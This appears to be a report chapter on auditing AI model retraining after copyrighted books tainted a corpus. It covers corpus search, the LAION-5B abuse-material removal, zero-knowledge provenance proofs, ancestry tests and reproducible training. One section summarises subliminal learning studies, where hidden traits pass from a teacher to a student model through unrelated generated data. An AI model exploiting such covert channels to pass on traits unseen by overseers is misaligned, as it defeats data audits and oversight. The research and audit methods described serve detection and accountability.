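Metadata can lead an examiner to miss a listed work or to report one that isn't in the corpus. A corpus file may have the wrong title or no ISBN, and an anthology may contain a listed story under a title that isn't on the list. A library catalogue can match thousands of listed titles without containing any of the books. The examiner can use titles to find possible matches but has to confirm each one in the text. The examiner also needs a rule for editions. If the list names the tenth edition of a textbook and the corpus contains the ninth, most of the text may be the same even though the ISBN differs.

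A usable order might count every run of at least 50 tokens that a document shares with a listed book, after normalization and outside the reference collection. It could then cap these tokens at 500 in any one document and at 1% of any book across the corpus. The review above would pass, but six such reviews quoting different passages would together exceed the 1% limit, so a seemingly lenient rule could be strict for a widely reviewed book. Liu and colleagues show that no single n is adequate, so the order should add a second test, such as a limit on the similarity of passages.

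### Estimating what the search missed

Once the order defines a copy, the examiner can measure how often the search misses one. Someone outside the search team makes altered copies of known texts and plants them in a test version of the corpus, without telling the team where. These copies should include poor scans, excerpts, lightly edited chapters and, if the order covers them, translations. If the team finds 940 of 1,000, the search catches about 94% of such copies, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If it finds all 1,000, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

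These figures help to interpret a search that finds no tainted books. With a miss rate of 6%, a single hidden copy has a 6% chance of escaping, and three copies have about a 0.02% chance of all escaping if the misses are independent. The misses may not be independent, because a search might catch every scan but miss most translations, in which case three hidden translations would probably all escape. The examiner should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of alteration, though these rates do not cover kinds that nobody planted.

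Sampling can help with that problem. The examiner draws passages that the search did not flag and has people compare them with the nearest matching book. As with random checks of the manifest, drawing from the whole corpus would rarely turn up one of a few hidden books, so it is better to draw from the passages that fell just short of the search threshold. If there are a million of these and readers find 3 copies in a sample of 3,000, the best estimate is 1,000 missed copies, with a plausible range of about 200 to 2,900. The examiner should then lower the threshold and search again.

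Shilov and colleagues used both ideas for research. The coin tosses gave them passages whose presence or absence they knew for certain, which is what makes plants informative. For SlimPajama, they scanned only 5% of the dataset and scaled up the counts, assuming that shuffling had spread the near copies evenly. That is reasonable for text with thousands of near copies, but if a book occurs only once, a 5% scan would miss it 19 times out of 20.

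### A corpus reissued after a search

LAION, a German non-profit, carried out such a removal on LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.8 billion captioned links to web images that is used to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined exact hashes with classifiers, searches for similar images and perceptual hashes, which are designed to change little when a picture is resized or compressed. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

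LAION (2024) explains that it had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 for another purpose, so it could compare them with lists of known abuse material without opening any image. Two child protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of images and links, and Thiel supplied 3,114 more. LAION removed all 2,236 links that matched. It also removed about 65 million entries that an automatic classifier rated as very probably unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. Every link in the new dataset was also in the old one, so the revision could not bring in new material.

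The results depended heavily on the lists. The Canadian organisation's 14 million hashes matched 1,129 entries, while the British one's 2.2 million matched only 18. With the British list alone, LAION could have published a "cleaned" dataset that still had more than 2,000 of the links it eventually removed. LAION claims only that the new version is free of suspected material known to its partners in July 2024. It calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of such links in the original dataset. That bound covers only exact matches to hashes on these lists, and Thiel's broader methods had flagged about a thousand more suspected instances. Some of those may have been harmless, and the classifier and keyword filtering may have removed others.

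LAION also passed on the correction without revealing which links led to illegal images. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the entries missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't single out the few thousand links to illegal images, because the filter also removed tens of millions of harmless entries. A developer could use the same method to correct copies of a corpus it had shared with partners.

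Reissuing the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old version. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse images.

### Comparing records that neither side will show

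All these searches assume that someone may read both the corpus and the tainted works, but sometimes the owner of the data can't allow that. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) considers a bank that suspects a company of training a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank may break European data protection law if it gives the records to an auditor as evidence. Sharma proposes a protocol that lets the auditor learn which training records came from the bank without seeing either side's raw data.

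The protocol relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The bank publishes a commitment to its set of records. Before it starts training, the company then publishes a commitment to each training record and another to each column of the data, such as age or credit limit. After training, it proves that it computed every training step correctly from the committed columns. The auditor derives a lookup key from the commitment to each training record. For each key, the bank proves either that the record is in its set or that it isn't.

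Sharma tested the protocol on public credit card data, using 4,096 training records, 5% to 100% of which came from the bank's set. The auditor identified every record correctly. Sharma did not try to forge any proofs, so the test shows only that the protocol works when participants are honest. The support for its resistance to fraud comes from the mathematical argument.

That argument has an acknowledged gap, because the company commits to its data twice, by record and by column, and the protocol doesn't prove that the two commitments describe the same data. A dishonest company could commit to clean records for the comparison and to columns from stolen records for the training. The keys also depend on the exact values in each record, so a stolen record with one altered value would appear new, just as an edited e-book does in a list of file hashes. Because the same record always produces the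 same commitment, anyone who can guess a complete record can also test the guess.

The protocol so far covers only linear and logistic regression, two simple types of model that predict from a weighted sum of their inputs. In Sharma's benchmarks, with at most 256 training records and 23 columns, a proof for one training step took the company up to about 3 seconds to produce and the auditor about half a second to check. Comparing records does not depend on the type of model, but it would also take a lot of storage and time at the scale of a language model. Each proof of absence is about 20 kilobytes and takes about 11.5 milliseconds to check, so proofs for 2 billion documents would fill 40 terabytes and take nearly nine months to check one after another.

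## How tainted data can return through checkpoints, synthetic data and distillation

Suppose the examiner's searches find none of the 200,000 books in the hypothetical developer's new corpus. The old model can still pass on what it learned from them to the new one in several ways, without the books appearing in the dataset manifest.

### Starting from the old weights

The simplest shortcut is to continue training from a checkpoint of the old model, which could save the developer most of the cost of the run. The new model then starts with everything the old one had learned, and the new data overwrites it only gradually. The developer could also copy just a few layers, average the old weights with another model's, or remove some of the old model's layers or units (pruning) and train what is left.

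Starting a run from a tainted checkpoint adds no text to the corpus, so a search of the corpus can't reveal it. The lineage record therefore has to identify the weights the run started from. If they were random, the record should give their hash and the seed and code that produced them, so that an auditor can regenerate the weights and compare. If they came from another checkpoint, the record should include that checkpoint's hash and lineage record, and so on back to a run that started from random weights. A developer that built on a downloaded model may be unable to complete this chain if the model's makers published the weights but no training records.

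### Learning from the old model's text and probabilities

The developer may also have the old model write some of the new corpus. The examiner's searches may catch a recited page or a retelling, but they won't flag a maths exercise or code from the old model, because it resembles no book on the list. For each generated document, the lineage record should add the model's hash, the prompt and the sampling settings to the manifest's entry, and it also has to cover that model's own training.

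Some of the old model's text may enter the new training data without the developer's knowledge, because people post chatbot answers on websites and crawlers collect them. A lineage record won't show this. The developer could limit its crawl to pages archived before the old model's release, but its corpus would then be out of date.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Training on the teacher's text is one form of it. In another form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each position in a document, the training program tries to reduce

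L = Σᵥ p_T(v) · log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

where v runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. L is zero only when the two agree on every token. An ordinary document supplies one correct token per position, while a teacher with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens supplies 50,000 numbers. The document itself can be anything, such as a Wikipedia article that appears in the manifest with a correct hash, and a search of the corpus will find only the article. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it, so the teacher adds no text at all.

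The lineage record has to list every model the training program consulted, with its hash, and any files of stored probabilities from a teacher model. An auditor can check this list against the code in the training transcript, because a program can't compute the distillation loss without the teacher's probabilities.

### Using the old model as a judge

The old model can also influence the new one without generating any of the text it trains on. The developer might use the old model to decide which web pages are good enough for the corpus, or to pick the better of two answers when training the new model to be helpful. The developer might also turn the old model into a reward model, which gives each answer a score that the new model learns to raise.

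Much less information passes this way. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a million choices convey at most 125 kilobytes, about the size of one compressed novel. A filter that accepts or rejects 2 billion documents could in theory convey 250 megabytes, though its decisions will mostly reflect general quality. But a preference or habit takes up far less space than a novel, so these limits don't rule out the new model picking up some of the old one's tendencies.

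A corpus search won't reveal a tainted filter either, because every page the filter accepted may be clean. The lineage record should include the hash of each model that filtered, labelled or scored data, along with its decisions. It should also list the rejected documents, or at least their hashes, because the manifest lists only the accepted ones and an auditor can't repeat the filtering without the rest.

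### What passes through unrelated data

Experiments published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggest that letting the old model write maths exercises may not be harmless, even though the exercises contain nothing from a novel. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A teacher model is told that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a program discards every answer containing anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the cat instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes shows the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning.

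The effect can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student built on Qwen2.5-7B named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, after training on a million such lists from the same model.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. In simplified form, let both start from weights w, and let the teacher's preference come from a small change d, so that its weights are w + d. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights near w. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

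s = η · Jᵀ J d, and therefore s · d = η · |J d|² ≥ 0

The student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer applies. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) gives an extreme example with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs for random noise still learned to recognise digits, provided it had started from the same random weights as the teacher.

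A retrained model normally starts from new random weights, so it matters a great deal for clean retraining whether a trait can pass only between models that started from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained teacher models to favour an animal, had them write number lists, and trained student models on those lists. They then compared each student with control students trained on lists from an unbiased model.

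| Family | What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 points |
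| OLMo | Starting weights, not corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo | Corpus, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

The gains are in percentage points of the probability that the student gives to the favoured animal. Transfer can happen without shared starting weights, but it is far stronger when teacher and student are the same model. The hypothetical developer's new model would have new starting weights and 99% of the old corpus, so the closest comparisons are the last Pythia row (all the Pythia models in the table learned from much the same text) and the third OLMo row. In both, the typical gain is a few points at most. If the developer reused the old seed for the starting weights, the second Pythia row, which has a larger gain, would be a closer comparison. Random starting weights contain nothing from the books, but reusing them would increase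 the influence of any text in the corpus that the old model generated.

Other tests of unrelated models gave mixed results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that a student built on Llama-3.1-8B named the cat in a few percent of its answers after training on the same million lists from Qwen, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction for three animals. For example, a Qwen student named the cat in 2.0% of its answers before training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher and in 1.2% afterward.

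New starting weights seem to offer less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text while a teacher with a preference for bears supplied probabilities for each token. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training with a reward model, since the teacher only scores what the student writes. But the teacher scores every possible token at every position, which gives the student much more information than one score per answer would.

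A student model can also inherit more complex things than a liking for bears. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words. A student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at counting from 27.3% to 59.8% correct. In a similar control experiment, a student trained on an ordinary model's answers did not improve. They also taught a teacher an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could have seen before. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained on the text alone explained none of it, although it learned the right answer format. In both cases, the teacher and student came from the same model.

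Nobody in these experiments recovered a passage of a book through subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) comes closest by citing Behrens and Zdeborová's finding that distillation can transmit information about memorised examples the student never saw. Subliminal learning is therefore a fairly weak reason to treat unrelated generated text as tainted under an order about copied expression, but a stronger one under a "no bad bytes" order.

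The effect is also fragile in some settings. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. It also depended on the standing instruction given with the question. A Qwen student's rate of naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, but was only about 13% when the test used none. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer with all weights updated, so adapters aren't essential. All of these language-model experiments fine-tuned a finished model. The hypothetical developer would instead mix the old model's text into the training of a new one from the beginning, where the effect could be much stronger or weaker.

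Better filtering of the generated text doesn't solve the problem. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured trace of the teacher's trait grew from 2.0 to 8.5 as the data grew from 10,000 examples to 60,000. The trace still grew from 1.1 to 7.1 when training ignored the first token in each example where the teacher diverged from the untrained student. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequency of each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models. An examiner who reads such documents one at a time won't find the signal, because it is in the statistics of the whole collection.

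### Testing two models for common ancestry

Inspecting the corpus may reveal nothing, so an examiner can compare the models instead. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. The examiner needs the weights of both models, which a court could order the developer to provide.

The tests depend on the numbering of a network's hidden units, the simulated neurons in its inner layers. This numbering is arbitrary, since swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. The random starting weights determine which unit does what, and later training rarely reorders the units. The examiner pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, whereas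 if they are unrelated, the pairing is random.

The examiner uses this to compute a p-value, the probability of so close a match between unrelated models. The calculation is exact if the training treated all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do, so the examiner can choose the rate of false alarms. With a threshold of 0.001, one unrelated pair in a thousand would raise an alarm. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models of the same design, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related ones. If the pairs were independent, a miss rate of about 4% could still produce that result. The tests worked even for a model that had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third as many as its ancestor had trained on. Two models with different seeds and the same training data did not appear related, which should reassure an honest developer that retrains on nearly the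 same corpus.

A dishonest developer could defeat this version by renumbering the hidden units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which matches the units in two different ways and checks whether the two matchings agree. Renumbering changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. This test also works for models of different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its false alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee, but its output behaved as a p-value should on the 141 unrelated pairs.

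*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that may help show whether a new model derives from an old one when the examiner can only send queries to the new model. Language models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to recent training examples than to earlier ones, and traces of this order survive further training. The examiner queries the new model for the probability of each sequence in a sample of the old model's training data, then checks whether later sequences tend to score higher. The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test takes many queries. If the old developer shuffled its data at random, an independent model should show no correlation beyond chance, so the examiner can set the false alarm rate exactly.

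Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of them. The test also detected the original order of the data in an OLMo model after 2.3 trillion further tokens of training, more than the entire hypothetical run, though this took 256 million tokens of queries. The examiner doesn't need the tainted books. A sample of Wikipedia articles and their positions in the old training order would be enough. If the examiner can see only the new model's text, not its probabilities, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another needs only a few hundred, but the examiner has to retrain part of the old model several times on reshuffled data.

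The same study shows that such a test can correct a model's documentation. According to its documentation, the public model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but the test matched it to the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Both tests can wrongly implicate an honest developer that reuses its old seeds. A new model with the old starting weights would look related to the old model, and a new run that kept the old shuffle but skipped the books would show the old data order. A retraining order should therefore require new seeds for both the starting weights and the shuffle.

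A clean result rules out less, because Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model with its own random start as independent. Their tests therefore don't cover data passed on through generated text, probabilities or labels. The derivatives that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested had all inherited weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) does address distillation. It introduces a "weight lens" that examines a single model's weights to identify an inherited trait, and the method succeeded for nearly every student model. But the traits were simple preferences, such as a liking for an animal, which are much easier to find than traces of 200,000 books. For data that may have returned through generated text, probabilities or labels, a court depends mainly on the lineage records.

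### How far the taint extends

The lineage graph of the hypothetical example has five links that an order might cut:

```
200,000 books
   |
   +--[A]-- copies in the new corpus ----------------+
   |                                                 |
old model                                            |
   |                                                 |
   +--[B]-- weights ---------------------------------+
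   |                                                 |
   +--[C]-- generated text and probabilities --------+--> new model
   |                                                 |
   +--[D]-- filtering, preference labels, rewards ---+
   |                                                 |
   +--[E]-- other companies' models --> web pages ---+
```

An order that bans only copies of the books applies only at point A in the graph. The FTC's "in whole or in part" formula arguably applies at every point, including E, where the old model's text helped train other companies' chatbots, whose text then reached the web. No developer could prove that it had complied with an order that broad.

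Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that a developer could train one model on infringing data, then train a successor on the first model's cleaned-up output, so that nobody can trace the successor to any particular work. They propose a broad remedy adapted from the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule in American criminal procedure, which excludes evidence that the police found through an illegal search. Once a court has ruled that a model's training infringed copyright, the owner of a work would only have to make a plausible case that a later model is "principally derived" from the first for the court to presume that the later model is tainted.

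The developer could rebut the presumption by proving an independent lineage with what Mukherjee and Chang call a "Provenance Packet", which would include hashed manifests, licences and a graph of checkpoint ancestry. Alternatively, it could show that it had removed the taint, either by a "curative rebuild" from scratch on a clean corpus or by effective unlearning. Mukherjee and Chang would prefer the developer to bear the full burden of persuasion, because only the developer has the records. US patent law has a similar rule for products that may come from a patented manufacturing process.

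Their signs of derivation cover B and C. A model is principally derived if it starts from the tainted weights, merges with them, is trained with the tainted model as its teacher, or draws a material part of its training data from text the tainted model generated. A footnote mentions that the influence can persist through AI feedback, but D is not among these signs, and E would probably be too remote.

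The opposing case starts from existing law. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the test in copyright is generally whether the final product infringes, not whether an unlawful step helped to make it. They cite Matthew Sag, a law professor, who says copyright has no poisonous-tree rule. Another law professor, Mark Lemley, warned in 2017 that a strict rule could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. He would consider the infringer's state of mind, how easily the owner could detect and stop the infringement itself, and how much the final product contributes of its own. American courts have also allowed companies to copy software as an intermediate step towards a new product that doesn't infringe. One federal appeals court excused a 0.23-second horn sample as trivial because ordinary listeners wouldn't recognise it, though another had refused any exception for trivial copying of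 sound recordings.

Mukherjee and Chang reply that Lemley's factors are unworkable after several generations of models, and that their own rule wouldn't reach trivial influence because the owner must first show material dependence. They don't say how much dependence is material. If the old model wrote 5% of the new corpus, or 100 billion tokens of exercises, and the books were 1% of the old corpus, multiplying the two gives the books a 0.05% share of the new one. That looks trivial, but the calculation assumes that influence is proportional to volume, and the letter-counting student gained a great deal from only 11,000 answers on other subjects. However, copyright protects an author's expression, and nobody has shown that expression survives in unrelated exercises. The rule's trigger would also leave out many disputes, including *Bartz*, where no court ruled that the training itself infringed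 copyright.

The amount of extra computing required is a better guide to where an order should cut. Cutting at B adds none, because any retraining from scratch already starts from new random weights. Cutting at C means replacing the exercises. By the usual rules of thumb, a clean model of the same size could write 100 billion tokens with less than 2% of the computing that the new run takes, though the developer would first have to find or train such a model. Cutting at D can take much more. If the old model had judged every document in the corpus, repeating that work with a clean model of the same size would take at least a third as much computing as the training, and nobody has yet measured the influence this would remove. An order could reasonably forbid B and C, allow D if the developer records it, and leave E alone.

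## Why two honest training runs differ, and what it takes to repeat one exactly

Corpus searches and lineage records cover only what the developer declares. To find out whether the run used any other data, an auditor can replay all or part of it from the training transcript. This is difficult because the same code, data and seed usually don't produce the same weights, even when the developer is honest and the auditor makes no mistakes.

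### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after almost every operation. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *RepDL*, show the effect with three 32-bit numbers:

(0.5 + 1,000,000,000) − 1,000,000,000 = 0

0.5 + (1,000,000,000 − 1,000,000,000) = 0.5

Near one billion, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 64 apart, so the computer rounds 1,000,000,000.5 to one billion and loses the 0.5. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.5 is kept. The differences in training are normally much smaller, but every training step adds up billions of products, and changing the order can slightly change each sum.

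Developers usually train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. The small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU are called kernels. In some kernels, each thread adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run. *DASH* (2026) measured the effect for attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, and found that with ordinary kernels the gradient (g in the update formula) differed by about 0.0001 between identical passes. Xie and colleagues explain that the choice of kernel can also vary, because some libraries time several kernels and use the fastest, which may be a different one on the next run.

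More differences appear when the auditor uses other hardware or software. GPU models with different numbers of cores divide sums differently. One compiler may turn a × b + c into a single instruction that rounds once, and another into two instructions that each round. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), the company Gensyn's report on a training run designed for outside checking, adds that Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU.

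In a large run, each GPU computes the gradient for its share of the batch, and a communication library adds these gradients together in an order that depends on how many GPUs there are and how they are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device, the result matched that of Nvidia's library to about one part in 100 billion, but the bits were different. In many training programs, the number of GPUs also affects which documents go into which batch, a much bigger change than rounding. A developer that loses a machine and restarts from a checkpoint on fewer GPUs may therefore change both the sums and the data order.

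A defective chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error. If the auditor replays that step on several sound machines, the results will match each other but not the record. The auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone whether a fault or undeclared data caused it.

The main source of variation is different when running a finished model. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which argues that chatbots give varying answers mainly because servers process requests in groups. The size of the group depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which numbers are added. An auditor checking a lineage record may therefore get a different text when rerunning the recorded prompt with the recorded seed, even if the record is accurate. To avoid this, the developer would have to generate the text with kernels whose results don't depend on the size of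 the group.

### How a rounding difference grows

Suppose two runs start from the same weights and use the same batches, and let δₜ be the difference between their weights after t steps. As long as it is small, the update formula gives approximately

δₜ₊₁ = (I − η · Hₜ) δₜ + rₜ

Here Hₜ is the matrix describing how the gradient changes when the weights change, I is the matrix that leaves δₜ unchanged, and rₜ is the new rounding difference from step t. Training shrinks the difference in some directions and enlarges it in others. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference grows by 0.1% per step overall. A difference of one part in 10 million would then be 2.7 times as large after 1,000 steps, about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps, and nearly as large as the weights after 16,000. The hypothetical developer's run has 500,000 steps, so two complete runs could end with very different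 weights. Replaying one segment of 1,000 steps from a shared checkpoint would leave a much smaller difference.

A small difference between two runs can grow during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes two short runs that were identical except for a slight change to one weight at the start. The finished models differed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions, and the earlier the change was made, the more they differed. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) compared several sources of variation, found that they all had similar effects, and traced this to the instability of training itself. An auditor who removes all but one source of variation may therefore end up about as far from the recorded weights as one who removes none.

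Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured how much variation comes from software and hardware alone. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, several times with the same seed on ordinary tools, then with different seeds on tools they had made deterministic. Average accuracy was 76.60% and 76.61% respectively. Yet two models with the same seed disagreed on 14.68% of the test images, almost as many as two models with different seeds (14.89%), so fixing the seed alone achieved very little.

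Such differences are too large to ignore for some uses. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that models trained on identical inputs to predict physical forces varied more than researchers would accept from a conventional quantum mechanics program.

### Three standards of reproduction

An order that only requires a "reproducible" run doesn't specify how close the repeat has to be. The parties could require identical bits, weights within an agreed tolerance, or similar behaviour, and these prove very different things.

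When a training run can be repeated bit for bit, the auditor can compare hashes of the two sets of weights and doesn't have to decide how large a difference to accept. A match shows that the recorded code, starting from the recorded checkpoint and using the declared batches, produces the recorded weights. Adding a page from a tainted book to one of the batches would almost certainly change the hash. Whether someone could forge a different set of batches that produces the same weights is a separate question. A match also doesn't show that the declared batches are free of the books or that the starting checkpoint was clean. A mismatch doesn't prove that the record is false, because a software update could also cause it.

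A tolerance lets the auditor use different hardware, but setting it requires measuring how far apart honest repeats end up and how far a forbidden change would move the weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports a comparison of this kind, averaged over ten pairs of models. The straight-line distance between the final weights was 1.1 for models trained on different GPU types and 133.2 for models trained on the same data in a different order. A limit of 10 would easily separate these two cases.

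Hiding a book changes the data much less than reordering a whole dataset does, though. In the hypothetical run, a batch of 4 million tokens holds about 490 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so one sequence from a tainted book makes up 0.2% of the batch. Whether the auditor could distinguish its effect from rounding error would depend on the length of the segment and the precision of the arithmetic. The auditor therefore has to set the limit from honest repeats of the model in dispute, on segments of the same length, and can't copy it from another case.

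Similar behaviour means that the repeated model gets about the same scores on standard tests. This can help a developer if someone suspects that the clean corpus is too poor to produce such a good model, because the repeat shows that the declared recipe can do so. Similar scores do not identify the training data. The 200,000 books were 1% of the old corpus, and a developer that secretly kept them could easily get the same scores as one that removed them.

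Different scores also don't prove that the data were different. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture twice on the same documents in the same order, once mostly in 8-bit arithmetic and once in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. After 400 billion tokens, the two models' losses differed by about 0.2 nats, or roughly a 20% difference in the probability given to the correct next token.

### Deterministic training and what it costs

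PyTorch, which many developers use to write training programs, has a deterministic mode that avoids kernels whose results depend on timing. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this determinism from reproducibility across hardware. A deterministic program gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software, but may give different bits on another GPU model. The developer can't add either property after the run, so an order that relies on exact replay has to require the one it needs before training starts.

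Making training deterministic on a single type of machine used to slow it down considerably. In 2021 Zhuang and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 746% on one GPU architecture and up to 241% and 196% on two others. The slowdown from making attention kernels deterministic has since become much smaller. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of two existing kernels, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, take 24% and 19% longer than their ordinary modes. With FoldAttention's own deterministic kernel, the time for a complete training step of a Llama model with 1 billion weights was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels.

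These figures suggest that a court could have a training run repeated fairly cheaply. The auditor would rent the same number of the same GPU model in the same layout, install the developer's exact software versions, rerun the training, and expect bit-for-bit identical results. This only works while those GPUs can still be rented, which may no longer be the case by the time a dispute reaches trial.

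Reproducing a run bit for bit across different hardware is harder. Xie and colleagues at Microsoft Research wrote RepDL, a library that replaces PyTorch's operations with versions that always round correctly and add in a fixed order. They say it can slow training "mildly" but give no measurements. It handles only 32-bit numbers, while developers increasingly train in lower precision, where the arithmetic varies between GPU designs. Microsoft's RepDL page describes the library as a research project for academic and non-production purposes.

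*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar library from Gensyn called RepOps. Matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a neural network, shows how it works. Each entry in the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once in any order, but it adds the products within each entry from first to last. The 2025 version also used only 32-bit numbers and ran on one GPU at a time.

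*OPEN-1B* extends the method to a cluster. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about four weeks. They fixed the order of addition on each GPU and between GPUs. Every random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the data order doesn't depend on the number of machines. The auditing program can therefore repeat one of the cluster's training steps on a single device by computing each of the 48 GPUs' shares in turn and adding the results in the recorded order.

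| What runs | Where it gives the same bits | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 and -4, deterministic modes (attention only) | Same GPU type | 24% and 19% |
| RepOps, Llama with 1 billion weights, one GPU | Different Nvidia GPUs | 67% on an A100, 374% on a T4 |
| *OPEN-1B*, 1.61 billion weights, 48 GPUs | Ordinary processors, Nvidia and Apple GPUs | About 420% |

The figure for *OPEN-1B* compares its 8-bit program with ordinary 16-bit PyTorch on the same six machines, where a slow network slowed PyTorch. The gap was wider on a single machine, where training took 6.8 times as long with the 8-bit program as with PyTorch. Neither figure includes the time spent hashing the model's complete state after every step, which was about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of that time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

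By the usual rules of thumb, the hypothetical run needs about 22 times as much computing as *OPEN-1B*, so exact reproducibility across hardware remains unproven at that size. A developer under a retraining order could reasonably object to a fivefold slowdown when making a run deterministic on one type of GPU slows training much less.

Donaghy and colleagues also overstate what their records prove. They write that the run results in a single hash that "definitively proves" they trained the model as declared. A hash that the developer computes proves this only after others have replayed the steps behind it. The researchers propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. They also describe RepOps as proprietary. In a court case, the auditor should inspect its source code, because a program that the developer supplies could falsely report a match.

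A newer approach would let the developer train at full speed and move the work to the auditor. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. To replay a whole run, the auditor would also have to reproduce all the other operations and the order in which the GPUs combined their results.

### Copying the developer's rounding decisions

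Srivastava and colleagues found a way for an auditor to reproduce a training run on a different type of GPU without fixing the order of every sum. They call the method optimistic verifiable training because everyone assumes the training was correct until an auditor challenges it.

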